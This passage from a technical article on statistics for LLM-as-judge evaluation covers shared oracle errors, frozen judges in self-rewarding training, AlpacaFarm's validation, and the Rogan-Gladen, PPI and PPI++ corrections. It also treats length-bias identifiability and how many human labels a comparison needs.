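Qwen3Guard may not be a poor oracle for this task despite its small size, because it only has to judge whether an answer is safe, which is its specialty. DeBERTa is similar in size, but Oh and colleagues used it to judge answers in general. They also trained their policies on DeBERTa's judgements, whereas Qwen3Guard supplied no training labels. Its good result as a scorer therefore doesn't show how it would perform as a labelling oracle.

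A small oracle without such a specialism can obscure a relationship that a larger one reveals. Liu, Liu and Cohan asked whether models that write better answers are also better judges. With GPT-4o as the oracle for both abilities, the rankings of 15 models by writing and by judging had a correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The correlation was about 0.9 with Llama-3-70B as the oracle and much lower with small models such as Llama-3-8B.

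As the paper notes, an oracle that answers at random would show no relationship. Even GPT-4o's result depended on discarding the half of its comparisons in which the verdict changed with the order of the answers. Without this step, the correlation fell to 0.79. If a result disappears under a weaker oracle, researchers should first check whether that oracle could have detected it.

### Freezing the judge

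Zhu, Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens when the labelling oracle changes along with the policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety prompts and counted a verdict as correct if it matched GPT-5's. The model's verdicts initially matched on 84.8% of answers. In the first round, they added errors by reversing a chosen share of the correct verdicts.

Without flips, answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. A flip rate of 5% reduced the gain to 0.3 points, and at 15%, quality fell by 13.3 points. Correcting some of the model's mistakes instead raised quality to as much as 95.6%.

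They then repeated the series with a frozen judge. Both versions received the same flawed labels in the first round and no added flips afterwards. In later rounds, one version used the updated model as its judge, while the other kept the original. The table shows the change in answer quality, in points. The first-round figures were calculated by subtraction from the published totals.

| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | First round | Later rounds, updated judge | Later rounds, frozen judge |
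|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1% agreement, the flawed labels did little damage by themselves. Nearly all the loss came later, when the model trained on those labels judged new answers. Using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge avoided this loss, even though the copy had the same initial weaknesses.

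A labelling accuracy of 72% can therefore be good enough with a fixed oracle but ruin training when the oracle shares its parameters with the policy. The threshold also depends on the model. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B's verdicts matched GPT-5's on 71.8% of answers before any were flipped, and its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in ordinary self-rewarding training.

Freezing the judge slightly lowers final quality when its labels are good. In ordinary training of the 8-billion-parameter model, final quality was 92.2% with the updated judge and 91.5% with the frozen one, a difference too small to interpret without repeated runs. A comparison between self-rewarding training and a method that uses a fixed oracle should include the frozen version as a third condition, because otherwise it can't show whether the labels or the changing judge caused any difference.

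### When oracles share errors

Oracles that make the same mistakes can agree about which method is better, as well as about single pairs. Suppose methods A and B are equally likely to be better before the comparison, and each of two oracles ranks them correctly 80% of the time. If one oracle ranks A higher, A is 80% likely to be better.

If the oracles' errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. Two verdicts for A therefore raise the probability that A is better to 0.64/0.68, or 94%. If the oracles always make the same mistakes, the second verdict adds nothing and the probability stays at 80%. If their errors are shared half the time and independent otherwise, it is 86%.

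Adding oracles doesn't solve this. If three judges agree, their verdict is 98% likely to be right if their errors are independent, but still only 80% likely if they always make the same mistakes. Judges can share errors because they started from the same base model, learned from the same preference data, or trained on another judge's verdicts. Models from different companies may also overrate the same things, such as length or confidence, if the people who labelled their training data did.

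All three GPT-5 judges used by Oh and colleagues favoured random selection on UltraFeedback, by 4 to 7 points, so the result doesn't depend on one particular size of model. But the judges come from one family and received the same prompt, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges.

A second oracle is most useful if it is unlikely to share the error that researchers suspect. If they worry that a reward model favours long answers, a judge that compares answers of matched length would be a better choice than another reward model trained on the same data. If they worry that the policy has stopped producing sensible text, benchmark accuracy or a count of empty answers may be more informative than another preference judge.

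If two oracles rank A and B differently, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, researchers can send human raters some of the prompts on which the oracles' verdicts differ. They should also send a sample of prompts on which the oracles agree, because the errors both oracles share can only be found there.

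## Checking and correcting the result with human labels

People can rank the same methods to test whether the judge puts them in the right order. They can also label a sample of the judge's comparisons, which lets researchers estimate the judge's errors and correct the win rates.

### Comparing the judge's ranking with a human one

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) ran a set of alignment methods twice, once with human labels throughout and once with simulated ones. The team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, Meta's open model, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. Crowdworkers and a pool of 13 simulated annotators, built from several language models and prompts, then compared pairs of this model's answers to another 10,000 instructions. People scored the policies trained on human labels, and the simulated annotators scored those trained on simulated labels, in both cases against answers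 from OpenAI's Davinci003.

The table shows the ten systems with both scores. The researchers did not train GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 or the original LLaMA 7B, so only the scoring differs for those four. Expert iteration trains on answers that best-of-N selection picked, and Binary FeedME fine-tunes on the winning answer of each pair.

| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
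| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. They differ on two pairs. People ranked the model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples above the one fine-tuned on 52,000, by 44.3% to 40.7%, while the simulation reversed the order, with 36.7% and 39.2%. People also ranked PPO above ChatGPT, by 55.1% to 52.9%, while the simulation put ChatGPT ahead by 61.4% to 46.8%.

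Dubois and colleagues do not consider either mismatch serious, because they do not expect more fine-tuning data to do much harm or a 7-billion-parameter model to be substantially better than ChatGPT. The gap between the two fine-tuned models in the human labels is also only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance.

The correlation of 0.98 is high partly because the human win rates range from 6.5% to 69.8%, which makes most pairs of systems easy to order. The ten systems form 45 pairs. The simulation correctly ordered all 39 pairs whose human win rates differ by at least 5 points, but only four of the six closer pairs. Even if the simulation had reversed five of those six, the correlation would still have been 0.93. A researcher comparing two similar methods therefore needs to know how accurate the judge is on close pairs, and six pairs are too few to estimate that.

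The paper also gives no human win rate for DPO, so it compares DPO with PPO only in simulation, where they tied at 46.8%. Many researchers now want to see that comparison made with human labels.

The validation supports using AlpacaFarm to choose a method more than it supports deploying the policies trained in simulation. Human evaluators gave the PPO policy trained on simulated labels a win rate of 43%, slightly below the 44% of the model it started from. PPO trained on human labels reached 55%. A group that picked PPO using AlpacaFarm would therefore have had to retrain with human labels to improve on the starting model.

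### Why the simulation needed noisy annotators

Dubois and colleagues varied the models and prompts that produced their simulated training labels, and deliberately made the labels less accurate by reversing 25% of them at random. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker did (65% against 66%), but its labels varied much less. The average disagreement between one label and the majority of three from the same source was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the noisy training pool and 0.10 for GPT-4.

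With human labels and the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell as the methods optimised the reward model harder. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the human results. The researchers suggest that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which training can exploit. In a further test, overoptimisation was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the random flips, but it also seemed to occur with the flips alone.

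Using the more consistent judge therefore led to the wrong conclusion about which method to use, but it produced a better policy. PPO trained on the single prompt's labels won 50% of human comparisons, against 43% with the noisy pool. Researchers need an oracle that reproduces human inconsistency to predict how methods behave with human labels, but usually not to train a good policy on the oracle's labels.

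### Judging answers and ranking systems

JuStRank, a benchmark that Gera and colleagues released in 2024, measures how well judges rank whole systems. The judge scores each system's answers, and the researchers aggregate the scores into a ranking and compare it with a human ranking. A judge can do well on this test and poorly on single answers, or the reverse.

In the Chatbot Arena test described earlier, Gemini 3 Flash never reproduced the human ranking of six chatbots, even though their human win rates were at least 5.8 points apart. Lee and colleagues then asked whether a modest number of human labels could correct such a ranking.

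### Correcting each win rate

The oldest correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978. It inverts the formula that turns a true win rate into a judged one:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{J}$$

Researchers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a small set of pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. They take *p*, the judged win rate, from the full set of prompts.

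In the earlier example of a judge that favours one method's style, method A had a judged win rate of 0.530, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.65. Method B had 0.565, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.60. *J* is 0.30 for both, so the corrected win rates are

$$\hat\theta_A = \frac{0.530 + 0.65 - 1}{0.30} = 0.60, \qquad \hat\theta_B = \frac{0.565 + 0.60 - 1}{0.30} = 0.55$$

These are the true values, and A is ahead again.

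Now suppose the researchers pool the human labels for both methods and estimate a single sensitivity of 0.675 and a single specificity of 0.625. The corrected win rates become 0.517 for A and 0.633 for B. The order is still wrong, and B's false lead has grown from 3.5 points to 11.7, because dividing by *J* enlarges the whole gap between the judge's win rates, including the part caused by favouritism. As long as *J* is positive, a correction with shared error rates can't change the order of two methods.

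Error rates published for other models or datasets carry the same risk, so researchers need labels on each method's own answers.

### What the correction costs

Estimated error rates are themselves uncertain, and the division by *J* magnifies that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues use this approximate variance for the corrected win rate, where *n* is the number of judged prompts, *m*<sub>1</sub> the number of human-labelled wins and *m*<sub>0</sub> the number of human-labelled losses:

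$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2\,\text{spec}(1-\text{spec})}{m_0} + \frac{\theta^2\,\text{sens}(1-\text{sens})}{m_1}\right]$$

More judge verdicts shrink only the first term. With 100 human-labelled wins and 100 losses for method A, and unlimited judge verdicts, the standard error is 0.11. If the researchers had ignored the judge and calculated A's win rate from 200 human labels, the standard error would have been 0.035.

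For the comparison between A and B, the correction gives an average lead of 5 points with a standard error of 16. The worse method would come out ahead in about 38% of such studies, compared with about 16% if the researchers used 200 human labels per method and no judge. The correction removes the bias, but it uses the human labels so inefficiently that the researchers would have done better using the labels alone.

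Lee and colleagues also worked out when the corrected estimate can have a smaller variance than an estimate from human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even with unlimited verdicts. They estimated the error rates of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the chatbot Alpaca-13B, and found that none was accurate enough. On AlpacaEval, another collection of human comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition when estimating GPT-4's win rate.

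Their method can somewhat reduce the number of labels needed by collecting more for wins or for losses, whichever contributes more uncertainty. It starts with a pilot of, say, ten wins and ten losses, and uses the estimated error rates to divide the remaining labels between the two. In a new comparison, however, researchers do not know which pairs are true wins until people have labelled them. If an alignment method loses 40% of its comparisons, finding 100 losses takes about 250 labels.

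### What happened on Chatbot Arena

Lee and colleagues split the Arena data at random 100 times, each time holding 10% of the pairs out of the ranking to estimate the judge's error rates. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the raw win rates were biased for all six chatbots, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% confidence intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they could separate a strong chatbot from a weak one but not two similar ones.

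The effect on the ranking depended on how good the judge already was. The table shows how often each approach reproduced the complete human order.

| Judge | Share of pairs used for calibration | Raw verdicts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the two judges that had distorted the ranking. It damaged GPT-4.1's ranking, which was already mostly right, because the uncertainty in the estimated error rates outweighed the bias they removed. With four times as many calibration labels, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too. (Its raw ranking did worse in the last row partly because fewer pairs remained for the judged win rates.)

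The table does not include a ranking of the chatbots by the calibration labels alone. That ranking might well have been better than the corrected one, since human labels alone had the smaller variance for every judge tested on the Alpaca-13B comparisons.

### Starting from the human win rate

The Rogan-Gladen formula uses the human labels only to estimate how often the judge errs. It leaves out the most direct evidence in those labels, which is how often people preferred the method. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from that human win rate and adjusts it using the judge's labels.

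Let *h* be the human win rate on the labelled prompts, *p*<sub>lab</sub> the judged win rate on the same prompts, and *p*<sub>rest</sub> the judged win rate on all the others. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta = h + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{lab}})$$

Suppose people prefer A's answer on 58% of 200 labelled prompts. The judge gives A a win rate of 50% on those prompts and 53% on the rest. The labelled prompts therefore seem slightly unfavourable to A, so the estimate should go up a little. Ordinary PPI sets λ to 1 and adds the full 3-point difference, giving 61%. This equals the judge's 53% plus the 8 points by which it underrated A on the labelled prompts.

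The full adjustment is too large when the judge is inaccurate, because much of the difference between 50% and 53% is noise in its verdicts. PPI++ refines the method by multiplying the adjustment by a weight λ that minimises the variance of the estimate. For a win rate near 50% and a large number of unlabelled prompts, the best weight is close to *J*. In this example it is about 0.29, so the estimate rises by 0.9 points, to 58.9%. If the judge were guessing, the weight would be zero and the researchers would report the human win rate unadjusted.

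Tuning avoids this loss because the human labels already support an estimate without the judge, and the judge's verdicts get less weight when they add little information. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, PPI++ has a smaller variance than ordinary PPI, which has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. The next table gives standard errors for method A, in percentage points, calculated from their variance formulas with 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judge verdicts.

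| Judge's accuracy on wins and losses alike | Human labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3.5 | 11.2 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 75% | 3.5 | 6.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

Neither version of PPI requires estimates of sensitivity or specificity, and both handle method-dependent error without modification. Researchers calculate the estimate separately for A and B, using separate human labels for each, and subtract one from the other. If the judge favours B, this bias raises *p*<sub>rest</sub> and *p*<sub>lab</sub> equally, so it cancels out.

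Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes, between 41 and 49 per pair of models, as human labels. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with PPI and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. An interval 0.96 wide covers nearly every possible win rate. For some combinations of judge and models, intervals computed from the judge's raw verdicts alone never contained the true win rate in 1,000 random splits.

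PPI++ did far better than the alternatives in this test, but it isn't clear that using the judges reduced the number of human labels needed. A simple 90% interval calculated from 41 to 49 human labels alone would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. Both judges were weak on these comparisons, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46, so they could add little information.

Unlike Rogan-Gladen, PPI requires the human-labelled prompts to be a random sample of the prompts under study. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and let the true win rate differ between the labelled and unlabelled data. This biased PPI but not Rogan-Gladen. With that judge, if the true win rate is 75% in the labelled data and 50% in the rest, the formula for ordinary PPI gives 60% instead of 50%.

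That is a reason to avoid reusing old human labels with PPI, but a weak reason to prefer Rogan-Gladen. Rogan-Gladen assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the data change, and they usually won't if the new pairs are closer in quality or the answers have a different style. Having people label a fresh random sample meets the assumptions of both methods.

### How much human labelling a judge can save

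The benefit of PPI++ depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. If people label *n* of *N* prompts, the result is about as precise as one from

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N)}$$

human labels without a judge. For a judge that is equally accurate on wins and losses, and a win rate near 50%, ρ is equal to *J*. With 200 human labels out of 10,000 prompts, a 65% accurate judge makes them worth about 219. A 90% accurate judge makes them worth about 536.

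Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, checked this formula in simulations. The paper recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, where the gain is roughly 1.5-fold. Below about 0.2, the gain is too small to justify the effort. For a win rate near 50%, these thresholds correspond to judge accuracies of about 82% and 72%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved more generally in 2024 that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its errors can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit matters most for the strongest models, because no better judge exists for them.

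An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and the judge rejects all of its wrong answers but accepts only three-quarters of its right ones. The judge is then also 80% accurate. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.375, so combining those verdicts with 100 human labels gives at most the precision of 160 human labels alone. As the model and the judge improve together, the gain approaches but never reaches a factor of two.

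In preference comparisons, disagreement between raters also limits how much a judge can help. If two raters give the same verdict with probability *A*, and wins and losses are about equally common, the squared correlation between any judge's output and one rater's verdict cannot exceed 2*A* − 1. When Rafailov and colleagues had raters compare DPO and PPO summaries, the raters agreed 65% of the time, which gives a maximum of 0.30. Even an ideal judge would make 100 single-rater labels only as informative as about 143 such labels used alone. Researchers could do better by collecting several labels per pair, but the extra labels cost money.

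### Why verdicts alone cannot reveal a length bias

Researchers who have no human labels sometimes try to remove a known bias statistically. If they suspect that a judge favours long answers, they can add a length term to the Bradley-Terry model and estimate it together with the quality of the answers. For answers *a* and *b*, with *a* shown first, the model becomes

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa\big)$$

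Here θ is an answer's quality, *x* is its length (or 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one), *c* is the judge's length bias and κ is its preference for the answer shown first. Fitting the model to enough verdicts is meant to separate θ from *c*.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng et al., 2026) shows that a judge's verdicts alone cannot separate the quality of answers from the judge's bias. For any number δ, adding δ*x* to the quality of every answer and subtracting δ from the judge's bias *c* leaves the probability of every verdict unchanged. Suppose an elaborate answer has an apparent score of 2.0 and a terse one 1.5. The verdicts fit equally well whether the elaborate answer is better by 0.5 and the judge is unbiased, or it is worse by 0.5 and the judge adds 1.0 for elaboration.

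The position term doesn't have this problem, because researchers can show the same two answers in both orders. They can't vary length in the same way, since changing an answer's length changes the answer.

Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts from four open models. They fixed the length bias at different values, refitted everything else and measured how much worse the statistical model fit the data. The difference was zero to four decimal places in all 48 sets, and increasing the number of verdicts 26-fold did not change it. The size of the correction in a "debiased" score from such a statistical model therefore comes from its prior assumptions, usually that length and quality are unrelated.

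They then tested fifteen judges on answers for which that assumption was true. Each set had 30 answers assembled from true and false statements, with elaboration added independently of how many statements were true. The task was to find the five best answers in each set. The table shows the share of those five that each judge's verdicts recovered, by the judge's degree of bias.

| Judge | Sets of answers | Without correction | With correction |
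|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Five inexpensive judges, including the first three in the table, gained between 0.20 and 0.32. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen were statistically significant, because the others had too few sets. The stronger models recovered all the best answers without help. But each was tested on only one to three sets, with answers built from simple facts, so the results aren't enough to show that strong judges have no length bias on open-ended text. In a separate check with equally good answers, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborate one every time, although it penalised obvious padding.

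When length does reflect quality, the length correction makes the results worse. In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries, people tended to rate longer summaries higher, and the correction reduced the share of top summaries recovered, from 0.52 to 0.43. Similarly, if alignment method B produces longer answers and wins more often, the correction may remove either the judge's bias or a real improvement in B.

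The exact result applies to models that give every answer its own quality score. A model with one score per method can estimate a length effect from differences between long and short answers by the same method. But treating that effect as bias requires assuming that a method's longer answers are no better than its shorter ones, which is again an assumption about quality.

Xu and colleagues suggest two ways to obtain the missing information. One is to write each answer in a terse and an elaborate version with the same content and have the judge compare them. A preference for the elaborate version directly measures the bias. With 40 such pairs per set, the data contained strong evidence about the size of the bias, while the same verdicts without the pairing contained none.

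Alternatively, researchers can use a few trusted labels to decide whether to apply the correction. With ten or more labels, this test never allowed a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. The trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true failure rate could be as high as 6% of sets. With 40 labels, the test allowed useful corrections only 59% of the time.

### A comparison in which the correction changed the verdict

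Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, a software package that applies PPI to common statistical tests, and illustrates it with a synthetic example of length bias. A student wants to know whether new instructions for plainer writing improve their program for giving feedback on practice job interviews. The student generates feedback on 60 interviews with each version, and a language model scores each piece of feedback out of 25. Arawjo made the plain version better by 1.5 points and gave the judge a preference for length that almost exactly cancelled this gain in the scores.

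The judge scored the plain version 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.15 to 0.98. The student would have concluded that the new instructions had no effect. The student then scored a random sample of 15 items per version by hand, without knowing which version had produced each item. After correction with these hand scores, the plain version was 1.43 points better, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

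The student could find this without suspecting a length bias, because PPI uses the human scores to correct for the judge's average error on each version, whatever its cause. This constructed example shows that PPI works when the human labels are good and the sample is random, but not how often real judges' errors hide an improvement of this size.

The usual check, measuring agreement between the judge's scores and the student's, would have missed the problem because agreement was high, with a coefficient of 0.83 out of 1. High agreement doesn't rule out favouritism towards one version. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, tests on raw scores gave the most false positives when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, because a judge with little random error makes a false difference look more certain. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but even at a Cohen's kappa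 of 0.81, conventionally "almost perfect" agreement, about 37% of tests found a difference that did not exist, compared with the intended 5%.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and treats 15 as the minimum, because PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them. Researchers should choose the prompts at random and have people label the same prompts for every method. They should keep these labels separate from any they used to improve the judge's prompt, since a judge tuned on the same labels will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.

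### How many labels a close comparison needs

Thirty labels may be enough to correct a large error, but they can't separate two similar methods. For a direct comparison, in which people see A's and B's answers side by side, Lee gives a simple formula in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*:

$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

The margin δ is the distance from an even split, so a preference of 55% to 45% has a margin of 0.05. The formula gives the number of human labels, *n*, needed for a 90% chance of detecting the margin in a two-sided test at the 5% level, leaving out ties. The table also shows how many human labels PPI++ would need with an unlimited supply of judge verdicts, which is *n* multiplied by 1 − *J*².

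| Share of people who prefer A | Human labels alone | With a 65% accurate judge | With a 75% accurate judge | With a 90% accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 260 | 240 | 200 | 95 |
| 55% | 1,050 | 960 | 790 | 380 |
| 52% | 6,580 | 5,980 | 4,930 | 2,370 |

A judge that is right 65% of the time reduces the number of human labels needed by less than a tenth. Asking people to compare A and B directly saves many more labels than adding such a judge. If people instead compare each method with a reference answer on separate prompts, detecting a 5-point gap between the two win rates with the same reliability takes about 4,200 labels in total, four times as many as detecting a 5-point margin in a direct comparison.

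Concentrating human labels on particular kinds of prompt rarely helps. Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread over many kinds of prompt, no allocation of labels does substantially better than sampling prompts in proportion to how common they are. Concentrating the labels helps only if most of the difference is in the chosen kinds, which Lee found was uncommon in Chatbot Arena data.

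Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin before deciding how many more to collect. In one example, A wins 56% of 50 judgments, which implies that the full study needs about 731 judgments. But a pilot of this size has a standard error of 7 points, so the true margin could easily be zero or twice the estimate. Researchers can avoid this by deciding in advance what margin would matter and calculating the number of judgments from that.

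Human labels often cost less than researchers assume. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers $242 to label 805 comparisons in 2023, or about 30 cents each. At that rate, detecting a preference of 55% costs about $315 and detecting one of 52% costs about $2,000, although expert raters would charge far more. These labels compare two particular policies, so a claim about the methods also requires spreading the labels over several training runs. A group that can afford only 500 labels can reliably detect a preference about 7 points above 50%. If it finds no difference, it should report that figure, because it could easily have missed a smaller preference for either method.
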